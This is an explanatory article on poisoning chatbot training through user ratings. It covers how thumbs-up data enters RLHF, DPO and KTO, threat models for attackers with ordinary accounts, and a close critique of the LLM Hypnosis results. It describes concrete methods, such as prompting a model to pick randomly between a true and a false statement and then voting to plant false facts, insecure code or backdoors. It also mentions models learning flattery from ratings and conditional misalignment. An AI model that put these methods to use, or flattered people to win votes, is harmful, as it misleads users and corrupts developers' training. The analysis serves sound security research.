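# Poisoning chatbot ratings: what attackers control, what it costs and what moves a model

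## How user ratings reach a chatbot's training

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users rate responses, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one. Some services add emoji reactions, and occasionally a user sees two responses side by side and picks one. The buttons and the logs that carry the clicks back to the company make up a *feedback channel*. Developers use some of this feedback to train new versions of the model and to choose between candidate versions.

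Training on user ratings gives outsiders a little influence over a model that everyone else will use. An *organic rating* comes from an ordinary user who is judging an answer and isn't trying to change the model. But anyone with an account can also submit ratings meant to change it. *Data poisoning* means planting or altering training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want a change that every user meets, such as a false claim the model repeats, or a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model with a backdoor looks normal to testers who don't know the trigger.

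*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that works through prompts and ratings alone, with measurable effects from a few hundred examples. In most published poisoning attacks, the attacker writes the bad examples, but someone rating a chatbot writes only the prompt, and the model writes the response. How far this result applies to a commercial service depends first on what the service does with a rating after a user submits it.

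### Training on human judgments

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a stage called post-training, which uses human judgments. The chatbot at this stage is a *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution. Training on feedback changes these probabilities.

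The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. Next they ranked batches of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. In the last step, the chatbot wrote responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them instead of humans, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

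To get from rankings to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by one point and 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

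A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough will find responses that score well and read badly. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which they call the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Reward therefore multiplies the starting model's probabilities. With β at 1, an extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives; with β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.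 For poisoning, this means that a response the starting model would practically never write needs a lot of reward before any user sees it. The amount depends heavily on β, which outsiders don't know.

### Ratings that train a reward model

Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, likes the result and presses thumbs-up. In the most direct adaptation of RLHF, the developer adds that conversation to a dataset of rated responses and trains a reward model on the dataset. A single vote doesn't compare two responses, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, so the developer can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a response will get a thumbs-up.

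In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that users can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a classifier on a million examples, a tenth of them with a heart, to predict whether a response would get one. The classifier's output, P[Love], was one of three rewards in training. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, were based on expert annotators' judgments and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the model and 0.3 in another. This weight is the *signal weight*, the share of influence that user ratings get among all the rewards in training.

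On this route, a thumbs-up affects the chatbot only by slightly changing the reward model, which then scores responses to prompts the voter never saw. An attacker's batch of votes can therefore affect everyone's conversations, but a single vote in a million has almost no effect, and the other rewards may push the chatbot in the opposite direction.

Academic researchers also build such reward models. *WildReward* (2026) presents one trained on 186,000 conversations, each labeled for response quality.

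### Ratings that go straight into the loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. They turned the solution above around, so that the reward of a response becomes β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains fits into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is a loss (the quantity that training makes small) for the policy itself. The method is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO:

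$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

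DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response, which side-by-side choices supply but the thumbs-up on the cover letter doesn't. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such single ratings. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. It takes r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of a response and z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall, as the reference point. An upvoted response has value σ(β(r − z₀)) and a downvoted one σ(β(z₀ − r)), and training maximizes that value. KTO therefore rewards the policy for making upvoted responses more likely, and downvoted ones less likely, by more than the general drift. Raising r for every response at once gains nothing, because z₀ rises too. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO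 did as well as DPO or better, even though it trained on only single up-or-down labels.

Some details of these losses bear on how much one dishonest vote can do:

- KTO needs a correction when one kind of vote is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights of 10 to 15 for each upvote, against 1 for each downvote, if downvotes are ten times as common. A developer who follows that advice gives the rarer vote much more leverage, whoever casts it.
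- KTO all but ignores an example once the policy's probability for it has moved very far from the reference, in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some protection against mislabelled data in this. The protection is missing at the outset, though: policy and reference are then identical, and a dishonest upvote has the same weight as an honest one.
- When people contradict each other about the same two responses, DPO can end up favoring the one that the *minority* preferred, provided the reference model already leaned that way. From the condition that Ethayarajh and colleagues derive, a 60–40 split with β at 0.1 requires a lean of about 58 to 1. Under its default weights, KTO moves toward the majority's choice.

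### Ratings that pick examples to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning needs good responses to copy, and users' votes can help find them. A developer could train directly on upvoted responses. Meta uses votes less directly for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes its use of *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt from user traffic, a reward model scores them, and the best one joins the fine-tuning set if it clears a threshold. The score rests mainly on annotators' preferences. Two predictors of user behavior also feed into the ranking, one for thumbs-ups and one for whether the user continues the chat within ten minutes.

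Nie and colleagues considered using these predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning but decided against it. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and give it at the end of the conversation, when the chatbot wishes them good night. A policy that maximized predicted thumbs-ups would learn to flatter people and say goodbye. Using the same signal for selection gives an attacker less influence than using it as a reward that training maximizes without limit, because the vote can promote only responses that a candidate model has already written.

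### Ratings that decide which model ships

The thumbs-up on the cover letter may also be used only to evaluate a model, without changing any parameters. Before a launch, developers commonly run an *A/B test*, in which a random share of users gets the candidate model, the rest keep the current one, and the developer compares metrics from the two groups. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the metrics the company looks at.

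An attacker who rates responses in an A/B test can't teach the model anything new and can only influence the choice between versions the developer has already built. The attacker also can't control whether their accounts are included in the test. Thumbs ratings may count for little next to other metrics. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, guesses that companies mainly track whether people come back, and Meta's week-long tests of its AI characters measured engagement.

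Old ratings can influence whether a model is released even without a live test. Han and colleagues propose running each new model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, scoring the output with P[Love], and holding back any model that scores worse than its predecessor. A poisoned reward model would then affect both how models are trained and which ones are released.

### What sets users apart from paid annotators

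In OpenAI's 2022 training method, customers supplied most of the prompts and contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues capped the prompts at 200 per user ID. With a feedback button, the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Nobody screens users or tells them what a thumbs-up should mean. A contractor who ranks nine responses in one sitting also produces 36 comparisons, while a user's thumbs-up gives one bit of information about one response.

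Most users never vote. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they don't fairly represent all conversations. They also noticed that users seldom reward a refusal, even when it is justified, and they call user feedback sparse, binary and "occasionally adversarial". Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, which is one reason they still use annotators' preferences as their main reward.

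An attacker has to compete with the number of organic ratings, which is far smaller than the traffic figures companies announce. At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages produce about a thousand hearts. Someone who rates every response can match that with a thousand messages.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Meta have said the most about how user ratings reach training. In May 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update that it then withdrew. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since the company had been collecting the data for years. Meta's researchers have described reward models, rejection sampling and live tests. They have also used DPO on the company's AI characters, but with internal safety data, image-generation data and older preference data rather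 than users' votes. Neither company has described using thumbs data directly in a DPO or KTO loss.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its model on users' behavior. As often as every five hours, Cursor turns what programmers do in response to the model's work into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the result. The account doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

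Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly of legal permission to train on feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's data page for consumers says that the company stores rated conversations for up to five years, separates them from the user's ID and may train on them. According to its data page for business customers, Anthropic does not train on their chats by default, but may do so if they rate them. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for developers, lets the company use thumbs, comments and preference votes to develop "machine learning technologies". For Gemini Notebook, a research assistant, Google's *What happens when you send feedback* rules out direct training of foundation models on users' content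 "unless you choose to provide feedback".

None of these pages explains how ratings reach training or how much weight they get, and permission to train on ratings doesn't prove that anyone does. Technical documents add little. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions "human-preference data" and user interactions without connecting either to the rating buttons, and in December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marked the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". RLHF Book's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that some applications train on the preferences they collect and others only use them to compare models. Neither users nor attackers can currently find out which of these happens to a thumbs-down on Claude or Gemini.

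## What an attacker with ordinary accounts controls

An attacker who wants to change a chatbot through its rating buttons has the same tools as every other customer, a text box and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend, and *LLM Hypnosis* provides the core of one for rating buttons. The developer trains on triples (x, y, f), where x is a prompt, y the response and f the vote. The attacker chooses x and f, but the model generates y by the same random sampling as for anyone else.

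A *user-level attacker* therefore decides what to ask, how to vote, how many accounts to use and when to use them. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating covers the entire conversation, so an attacker can write pages of context before the one response that gets a vote. Anthropic also stores the user's custom styles and any text pasted into the chat. Timing gives the attacker less control than prompts do. The attacker can submit everything in a weekend or spread it over a year, but a developer who pools and shuffles months of ratings will erase most of the difference.

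The developer controls everything that happens after users submit their ratings, including which ratings enter training, how much weight they get and which training method is used. All, some or none of an attacker's dishonest votes may therefore become training examples. OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new reward signals, so these settings may change from one update to the next.

### Attackers with other powers

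Much of the research on poisoned feedback assumes a different attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes that one of the developer's own annotators is malicious. This person writes prompts, receives two responses to each and marks one as less harmful. Like a user, an annotator can't write the responses. But the developer collects annotators' labels for training, so they are far more likely to reach the reward model than a user's thumbs-up. The annotator also sees responses from a model that hasn't yet had its safety training, which readily writes things that a finished chatbot refuses to write. For their experiments, Rando and Tramèr took an existing dataset of comparisons, added a trigger word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels, so they didn't have to elicit any responses themselves.

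In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker also writes the responses. Developers often train on public preference datasets, and this attacker adds entries to one, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 to write answers that praised or criticized a named target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, but otherwise stayed close to the answers people had preferred. The attacker can pair an ordinary question with exactly the answer they want and choose which answer it is preferred over. They don't control how developers then use the dataset.

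*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a label flipper, an attacker who can't add comparisons to a completed dataset and can only reverse the choices recorded in it. The attacker looks for the smallest set of reversals that moves the policy to a chosen target. For a simplified class of policies, Yang and colleagues prove that each reversal shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a vector that stays the same throughout training. Finding the attack then means choosing vectors that add up to the right sum.

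Their derivation also shows that a user has less power than an attacker who can reverse votes. A reversal removes an honest vote and adds a dishonest one, while a user can only add votes. At the start of training, adding a dishonest vote on the same pair of responses has half the effect of a reversal. A user also can't solve the puzzle, because that requires seeing everyone else's ratings.

Some companies also sell reinforcement learning as a service. *Bait* (2026) describes a scenario in which the customer supplies the tasks and the reward function, while the provider generates the responses and updates the weights. This customer controls the whole reward, whereas an ordinary user controls only a few of the votes that make up one of several signals. But the training changes only the customer's own version of the model, not the one used in the provider's public chatbot.

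| Attacker | Prompts | Response text | Labels or rewards | Entry into training | Which model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with ordinary accounts | Writes them | Influences it through the prompt | Votes on own conversations | Developer decides | The public chatbot |
| Paid annotator | Writes them | Influences it through the prompt | Picks the better of two responses | Likely, since the developer pays for the labels | The developer's model |
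| Party who inserts pairs | Chooses them | Writes both responses | Sets them | Depends on who uses the dataset | Any model trained on the dataset |
| Label flipper | No control | No control | Reverses existing ones | Depends on who uses the dataset | Any model trained on the dataset |
| Fine-tuning customer | Supplies the tasks | Influences it through tasks and rewards | Defines the whole reward | Certain | The customer's own version |

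None of the five chooses the training algorithm. The standard terms for attackers don't fit a chatbot user well. In a taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a "clean-label" attacker controls training examples but not their labels, whereas someone with a thumbs-up button fully controls the label and only partly controls the example.

### What the attacker might want

Planting one false fact is the narrowest goal. In the running example in *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker wants the chatbot to describe an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker can use every vote on that single claim and a handful of questions about it. Hardly any honest users will ask about wags, so hardly any honest ratings will offset the attacker's. That advantage shrinks when the false claim concerns something people ask about every day, such as where the stock market is heading.

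Slanting a model's answers on a topic is a broader goal. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, the attacker wants more answers that mention an entity in a chosen tone, whatever the question, so the poisoned examples have to cover many kinds of prompts. The attacker can find suitable responses with little trickery, because any chatbot will say something nice about a soft drink if the subject comes up. But honest users also rate such answers, according to their own views, which makes the attack harder.

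An attacker planting a backdoor faces almost no competing ratings from honest users, because nobody else types the trigger. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. An account holder can have both by rating answers and coming back later to type the trigger. Rando and Tramèr add the requirement that the model stay safe without the trigger, since otherwise routine testing would expose the attack. Backdoors are usually meant to unlock harmful answers, which makes them hard for a user to plant, because the attacker first has to get the chatbot to write harmful answers and then upvote them.

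General degradation is the crudest aim and corresponds to what NIST calls an availability breakdown. The attacker upvotes bad answers and downvotes good ones on every subject, so they don't need to elicit particular responses. But every rating from a genuine user counts against the attacker, and the number of votes needed grows with the size of the service. Developers' tests also catch a model that has become worse at everything more easily than any other kind.

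Finally, an attacker may want to tip a launch decision. Suppose a candidate model in an A/B test has received 10,000 votes, of which 80% are thumbs-up. About 530 extra upvotes would lift it to 81%, which might matter in a close race. The votes help only if the attacker can tell which model is answering, because blind upvotes would raise both models' scores and leave the comparison unchanged. OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users, which makes each vote count for more but keeps most of the attacker's accounts out. This goal suits an attacker who already likes or dislikes a particular candidate.

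### The price of a usable response

For every goal that depends on particular words, a user has a problem that someone who writes the responses doesn't have. A vote can only reinforce something the model has already written. The *elicitation rate* p is the probability that the attacker's prompt makes the model produce the response the attacker wants to reward. If the attempts are independent, collecting n such responses takes on average

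$$\frac{n}{p} \ \text{prompts, with a standard deviation of}\ \frac{\sqrt{n(1-p)}}{p}$$

The number 250 serves here only as an example. It is well known from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which showed that 250 planted documents could teach models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the attack failed. The attacker wrote every document freely, and the documents went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't follow that 250 thumbs-ups would achieve anything similar.

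At p = 0.5, an attacker needs about 500 prompts, give or take 22, to collect 250 responses worth upvoting. At p = 0.001, the attacker needs about 250,000 prompts, give or take 16,000. An account that sends 100 prompts a day would need five days in the first case and almost seven years in the second.

Published attack sizes don't include this factor. According to the appendix of *LLM Hypnosis*, a script assembled the training examples and assigned the votes, so the paper's counts are of examples in the training set. An attacker on a live service would have to multiply those counts by 1/p, then increase the result to make up for any ratings the developer discards.

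The attacker can also use failed attempts by downvoting them. The training data in *LLM Hypnosis* includes such votes, with a thumbs-down for the truthful answer. At p = 0.5, the 500 prompts yield about 250 upvotes for the false answer and 250 downvotes for the true one. When p is tiny, almost all the attacker's votes are downvotes, which are imprecise. A downvote makes one response less likely and all the alternatives together more likely, without singling out the one the attacker wants.

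### How a prompt can supply its own answer

The attack therefore depends on p, which is tiny for a specific false sentence in response to an ordinary question. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each token in a 20-token sentence had a 70% chance, which is generous for a false sentence, the model would produce the full sentence only about once in 1,250 attempts.

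The attacker can change this by putting the sentence into the prompt and asking the chatbot to repeat it. Repeating text is about the easiest task for a chatbot. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces the whole 20-token sentence 82% of the time. The attack becomes more reliable as chatbots get better at following instructions.

Outright repetition has a drawback, though. *LLM Hypnosis* lists three properties of a useful example: its prompt should resemble the questions the attacker cares about, it should produce the wanted answer reasonably often, and it should not produce that answer every time. The last condition matters because training on an upvote is meant to make a response more likely, which is impossible if the response is already certain.

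In a simplified model, an attacker's upvotes have the most effect when the chatbot already gives the target response about half the time. Suppose each complete response is one option with its own score, and the model computes the probabilities from these scores. Training on an upvoted response raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that response. The attacker can upvote the response only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The expected increase per prompt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

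*LLM Hypnosis* elicits the false sentence by putting both a true and a false sentence into the prompt and asking the model to choose between them at random. This worked in 43% to 68% of attempts, depending on the model. At those rates, an attacker needs roughly 370 to 580 prompts to get the 250 examples, so being unable to write the response directly is hardly an obstacle.

"The attacker cannot control the response" is therefore true in a technical sense. A user can get almost any harmless-looking sentence into the response y, but can't pair it with an arbitrary prompt x. Someone who inserts pairs into a dataset can place the false description of a wag directly below the question "What is a wag?", and the model will train on exactly the exchange the attacker wants to see later. A user can place the same description only below a prompt that already contained it. Whether this constraint on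 the pair protects anyone depends on how much of what the model learns from the strange prompt carries over to the normal question.

### What still gets in the way

Chatbots often refuse requests for harmful text, and then p is close to zero again. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which had no hostile purpose, needed prompts that bring out harmful behavior, such as bad medical advice. Direct instructions often failed, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests, so the researchers generated ten rephrasings and picked the best, which asked for role-play. A user-level attacker who wants a backdoor for harmful answers would have to search for a working prompt in the same way, on a commercial model that may have stronger safeguards. A chatbot will usually repeat a false claim about an animal, or a line of code with a weak security setting, because neither looks dangerous in the same way.

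The prompts are also conspicuous. Few people ask a chatbot to choose at random between two statements about the same company, and hardly anyone does so 250 times and always upvotes the same outcome. A developer who reads a sample of the upvoted conversations would probably notice. Automatic detection is difficult because many honest prompts also contain most of the response. Someone who pastes in a letter for proofreading gets nearly the same letter back and may well upvote it. A filter that dropped every rating with a large overlap between prompt and response would drop those ratings too.

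One obstacle is that the model may change its behavior only on the prompt used in training. The simplest thing to learn from an upvoted coin flip is that coins should land on heads, and a model can learn that without changing what it says about wags. Research on *inoculation prompting*, a technique for keeping unwanted habits out of a model, suggests that this happens a lot. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When the team added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

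In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly various prompts elicited an unwanted behavior before training, and how well the same prompts kept the model from learning it. In four of five cases, prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly also tended to prevent more of the learning, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt elicited the behavior at all. If the pattern holds for ratings, an attacker who raises p by asking more plainly gets examples with less effort, but each one teaches the model less.

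That condition may not hold, because both teams used supervised fine-tuning and neither trained on votes. Asking a model to choose randomly between two sentences is also a weaker request than ordering it to behave in a certain way. *LLM Hypnosis* adds the ordinary question to the end of the attack prompt, in the hope that the model will connect the false answer with that question. The attacker thus moves x as close to the target as p allows.

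A lesson tied to a prompt can also do harm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then behaved well on general questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, a category that includes harmful and hostile replies. None were misaligned when the same complaint was about a road trip. Behavior trained with inoculation prompts also came back when a later prompt had a similar form, even if it had the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the internal states that prompts produce before the model answers predicted such returns better than similar wording did. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in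 one family of models.

If a model shows what it learned only in certain contexts, an attacker trying to spread a false fact has mostly failed, since the public won't use those contexts, but one who wants a backdoor has come close to the goal. Dubiński and colleagues found the effect weaker, though still present, when the model trained on its own responses, as it normally does when it learns from ratings of its answers.

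### What the attacker can't see

In NIST's terms, this is a *black-box* attack. The attacker can send prompts and read the answers, but knows little or nothing about how the model was trained. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say on their data pages when they train on ratings or how they select which ratings to use.

Knowing release dates helps an attacker only a little. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. After the update that it withdrew in spring 2025, the company admitted that it hadn't said enough in its release notes about what had changed. Someone who submitted votes in March couldn't tell whether the next update included them. The chatbot may also have changed, so the next version may refuse a prompt that had an elicitation rate of 50% in the previous one.

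If an update appears and the chatbot still denies that wags exist, the attacker learns almost nothing about why. The developer may have filtered out the votes, given them a low weight, trained on ratings from a different month or not trained on ratings at all. The model may also have been trained on the votes but learned something about coin flips instead. Each explanation calls for a different response, such as adding accounts, changing the prompts, waiting or giving up. Researchers don't have this problem, because they can train a model, test it and change the settings. *LLM Hypnosis* reports 45 runs across ten configurations for open-ended answers alone. An attacker can do the same on a model with public weights, but has to guess how well the results carry over to a commercial service whose data and β are unknown.

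Cursor's coding assistant is an exception on timing because its five-hour training cycle would let an attacker see on the same day whether anything had changed. However, according to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions, and the training signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches. A few hundred planted interactions would have to have a noticeable effect despite that volume and noise.

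## Experiments in which attackers only prompt and vote

Unlike outside attackers, researchers can train a model on the dishonest votes and see the result. Almog Hilel and three colleagues at MIT and IBM Research did this in *LLM Hypnosis*, which appeared in July 2025 and was revised in 2026. It comes closest to testing a real user-level attacker, because an ordinary user could have produced all its poisoned examples by prompting and voting. In two older studies the attacker is also a chatbot user, but neither study involves voting.

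### How the attack works

The attacker asks the chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the response if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. These conversations mislead nobody. The attack works only if the model later favors the false statement when someone asks about the subject directly, with neither statement in the prompt to copy.

Hilel's team tested the random choice alone ("Flip") and with the plain question added at the end ("Flip + Q").

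In the revised version, the prompt produced the false statement in 43% of attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5, 47% with a Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr-7B, the open 7-billion-parameter model that the team then trained. The prompt can therefore also elicit the false statement from a much stronger model, but the GPT-5 result doesn't show what GPT-5 would learn from the votes.

### Why an even split helps the attacker

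The advantage of an elicitation rate near one half also follows from KTO, the loss with which the team trained Zephyr, once the downvotes are counted too. For one vote the loss is

$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,(r - z_0)\big)$$

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The response's reward r and the general drift z₀ are both zero at the start of training. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 there, so every vote pushes the log-probability of its response up or down with the same strength, β/4.

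Training moves the model's internal scores, and the probabilities follow. Suppose the attack prompt leaves only two possible replies, and the false one has probability p. Let s be the gap between their scores, so that p = σ(s). When s grows, log p rises at the rate 1 − p, and the log-probability of the true reply falls at the rate p. An upvote on the false reply therefore pushes s up by (β/4)(1 − p), and a downvote on the true reply pushes it up by (β/4)p. The attacker gets to cast the first kind of vote in a fraction p of attempts and the second kind in the rest. The average push per prompt is

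$$\frac{\beta}{4}\big[p(1-p) + (1-p)p\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

This is largest at p = 1/2. GPT-5's rate of 43% gives 98% of the maximum, and Zephyr's 68% gives 87%, so the attacker has little reason to adjust the prompt. The downvotes contribute exactly as much as the upvotes. An attacker who upvoted both replies would have no effect, because the two terms would cancel.

The formula describes only the choice inside the attack prompt. It can't tell us how much of the push reaches the plain question.

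### What the trained model preferred

The basic experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users' feedback. The team trained on the data once, with β at 0.1, updating a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With batches of 33, this took about 60 updates, each using about three poisoned examples on average. A run took less than an hour on one H100 chip.

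The researchers tested Zephyr by asking which of two statements about wags was correct, and counted an answer as poisoned if the model gave the false statement the higher probability. This happened 5% of the time before the attack. After training, it happened 51% of the time with Flip and 65% with Flip + Q.

For comparison, they trained a model on the plain question paired directly with the false answer, as an attacker who can insert examples into a dataset would do. That model chose the false statement 97% of the time. Having to go through the prompt thus reduced the effect by between a third and a half. The research on inoculation prompting would have suggested a larger reduction.

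The attack had few visible effects elsewhere. On TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering many school and university subjects, Zephyr scored 63.2% before training and about 60% afterwards. A developer who checked only benchmarks of this kind would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The 51% is close to what guessing would give, since the test offers two statements to choose from. Zephyr went from nearly always choosing the statement that the invented animal, the wag, doesn't exist to choosing each statement about equally often. That is a real change, but too small to show that the model treats wags as real. The test may also somewhat overstate the effect. According to the appendix, at least some of its false statements came from a file that also supplied the training examples, so the model could have favored sentences it had already seen.

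The team then tested four invented financial headlines, among them an emergency interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve and a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The poisoned model chose the false headline about 81% of the time. Without poisoning, Zephyr chose it 34% of the time, a much higher baseline than in the wag experiment. The researchers attributed the unpoisoned model's errors to a small model's tendency to hallucinate.

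With these headlines they also varied the amounts, from 0 to 1,000 poisoned examples and from 0 to 10,000 clean ones. They trained 240 models for each combination, so luck in a single run can't explain the pattern. The revised version of the paper gives 73% for 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, while the first version gives the same 73% for 1,000 among 10,000. Both can be true if the effect levels off early, but the poison share is 1% in the revised version and 9% in the first, so extrapolating from them to a large service gives very different answers.

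The clean examples also did little to counteract the attack. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so training on it again should hardly change the model. This isolates the effect of the attack, but honest users of a real chatbot would also ask about interest rates and rate the answers, and the clean data included no such ratings.

### Preferring a false statement and writing one

Users ask chatbots questions rather than giving them two statements to compare. When the model was tested with open-ended questions, the false facts mostly did not appear in its answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the attack's success rate was only 16%.

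The two results are consistent because a false sentence can become more likely than the true one and still be rare. Suppose Zephyr would write a specific true sentence once in a million answers and the false one once in a hundred million. If training made the false sentence a thousand times as likely, it would be ten times as likely as the true one, and the attack would succeed on the multiple-choice test. Someone who asked the plain question would still see the false sentence only once in 100,000 answers. These numbers are invented, but any specific long sentence starts out very improbable. The 16% is therefore the more relevant figure for an attacker who wants to deceive the public, and reaching it required a training set that was half poison.

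The researchers also rewarded insecure Python code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. In the paper's first version, the poisoned model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% before poisoning. The revised version reports 60%. The first version's training set had 5,000 examples, of which 2,000 (40%) were poisoned, yet that version concludes from this experiment that a few hundred votes are enough.

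The revised version also replaces KTO with DPO, under which the effect was 11% and 5%. *LLM Hypnosis* calls this comparable to the effect under KTO and concludes in its new abstract that the weakness doesn't depend on the loss. The DPO figures are not far from KTO's 16% in open-ended answers, but they are far below the 51% to 81% in the multiple-choice tests that made the paper known.

### What the revision changed

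The first version tested only KTO and only multiple-choice preferences. It acknowledged that it covered just two invented facts, four headlines, one code flaw and one trained model. The revision added the open-ended answers, the elicitation rates and DPO. The subtitle, which had included "Unauthorized Knowledge Injection to All Users", includes "Fragility of RLHF" in the version listed by the ICLR conference.

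The new experiments improve the paper but weaken its main claim. According to the revised abstract, preference training can perform "durable knowledge-level updates". The multiple-choice results show that votes on a strange prompt can change what a model prefers in an ordinary one, which many people had doubted. But a model that has learned a fact should usually state it when asked, and Zephyr usually didn't. No one seems to have independently replicated the result yet, either.

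### Chatbots that copy their users

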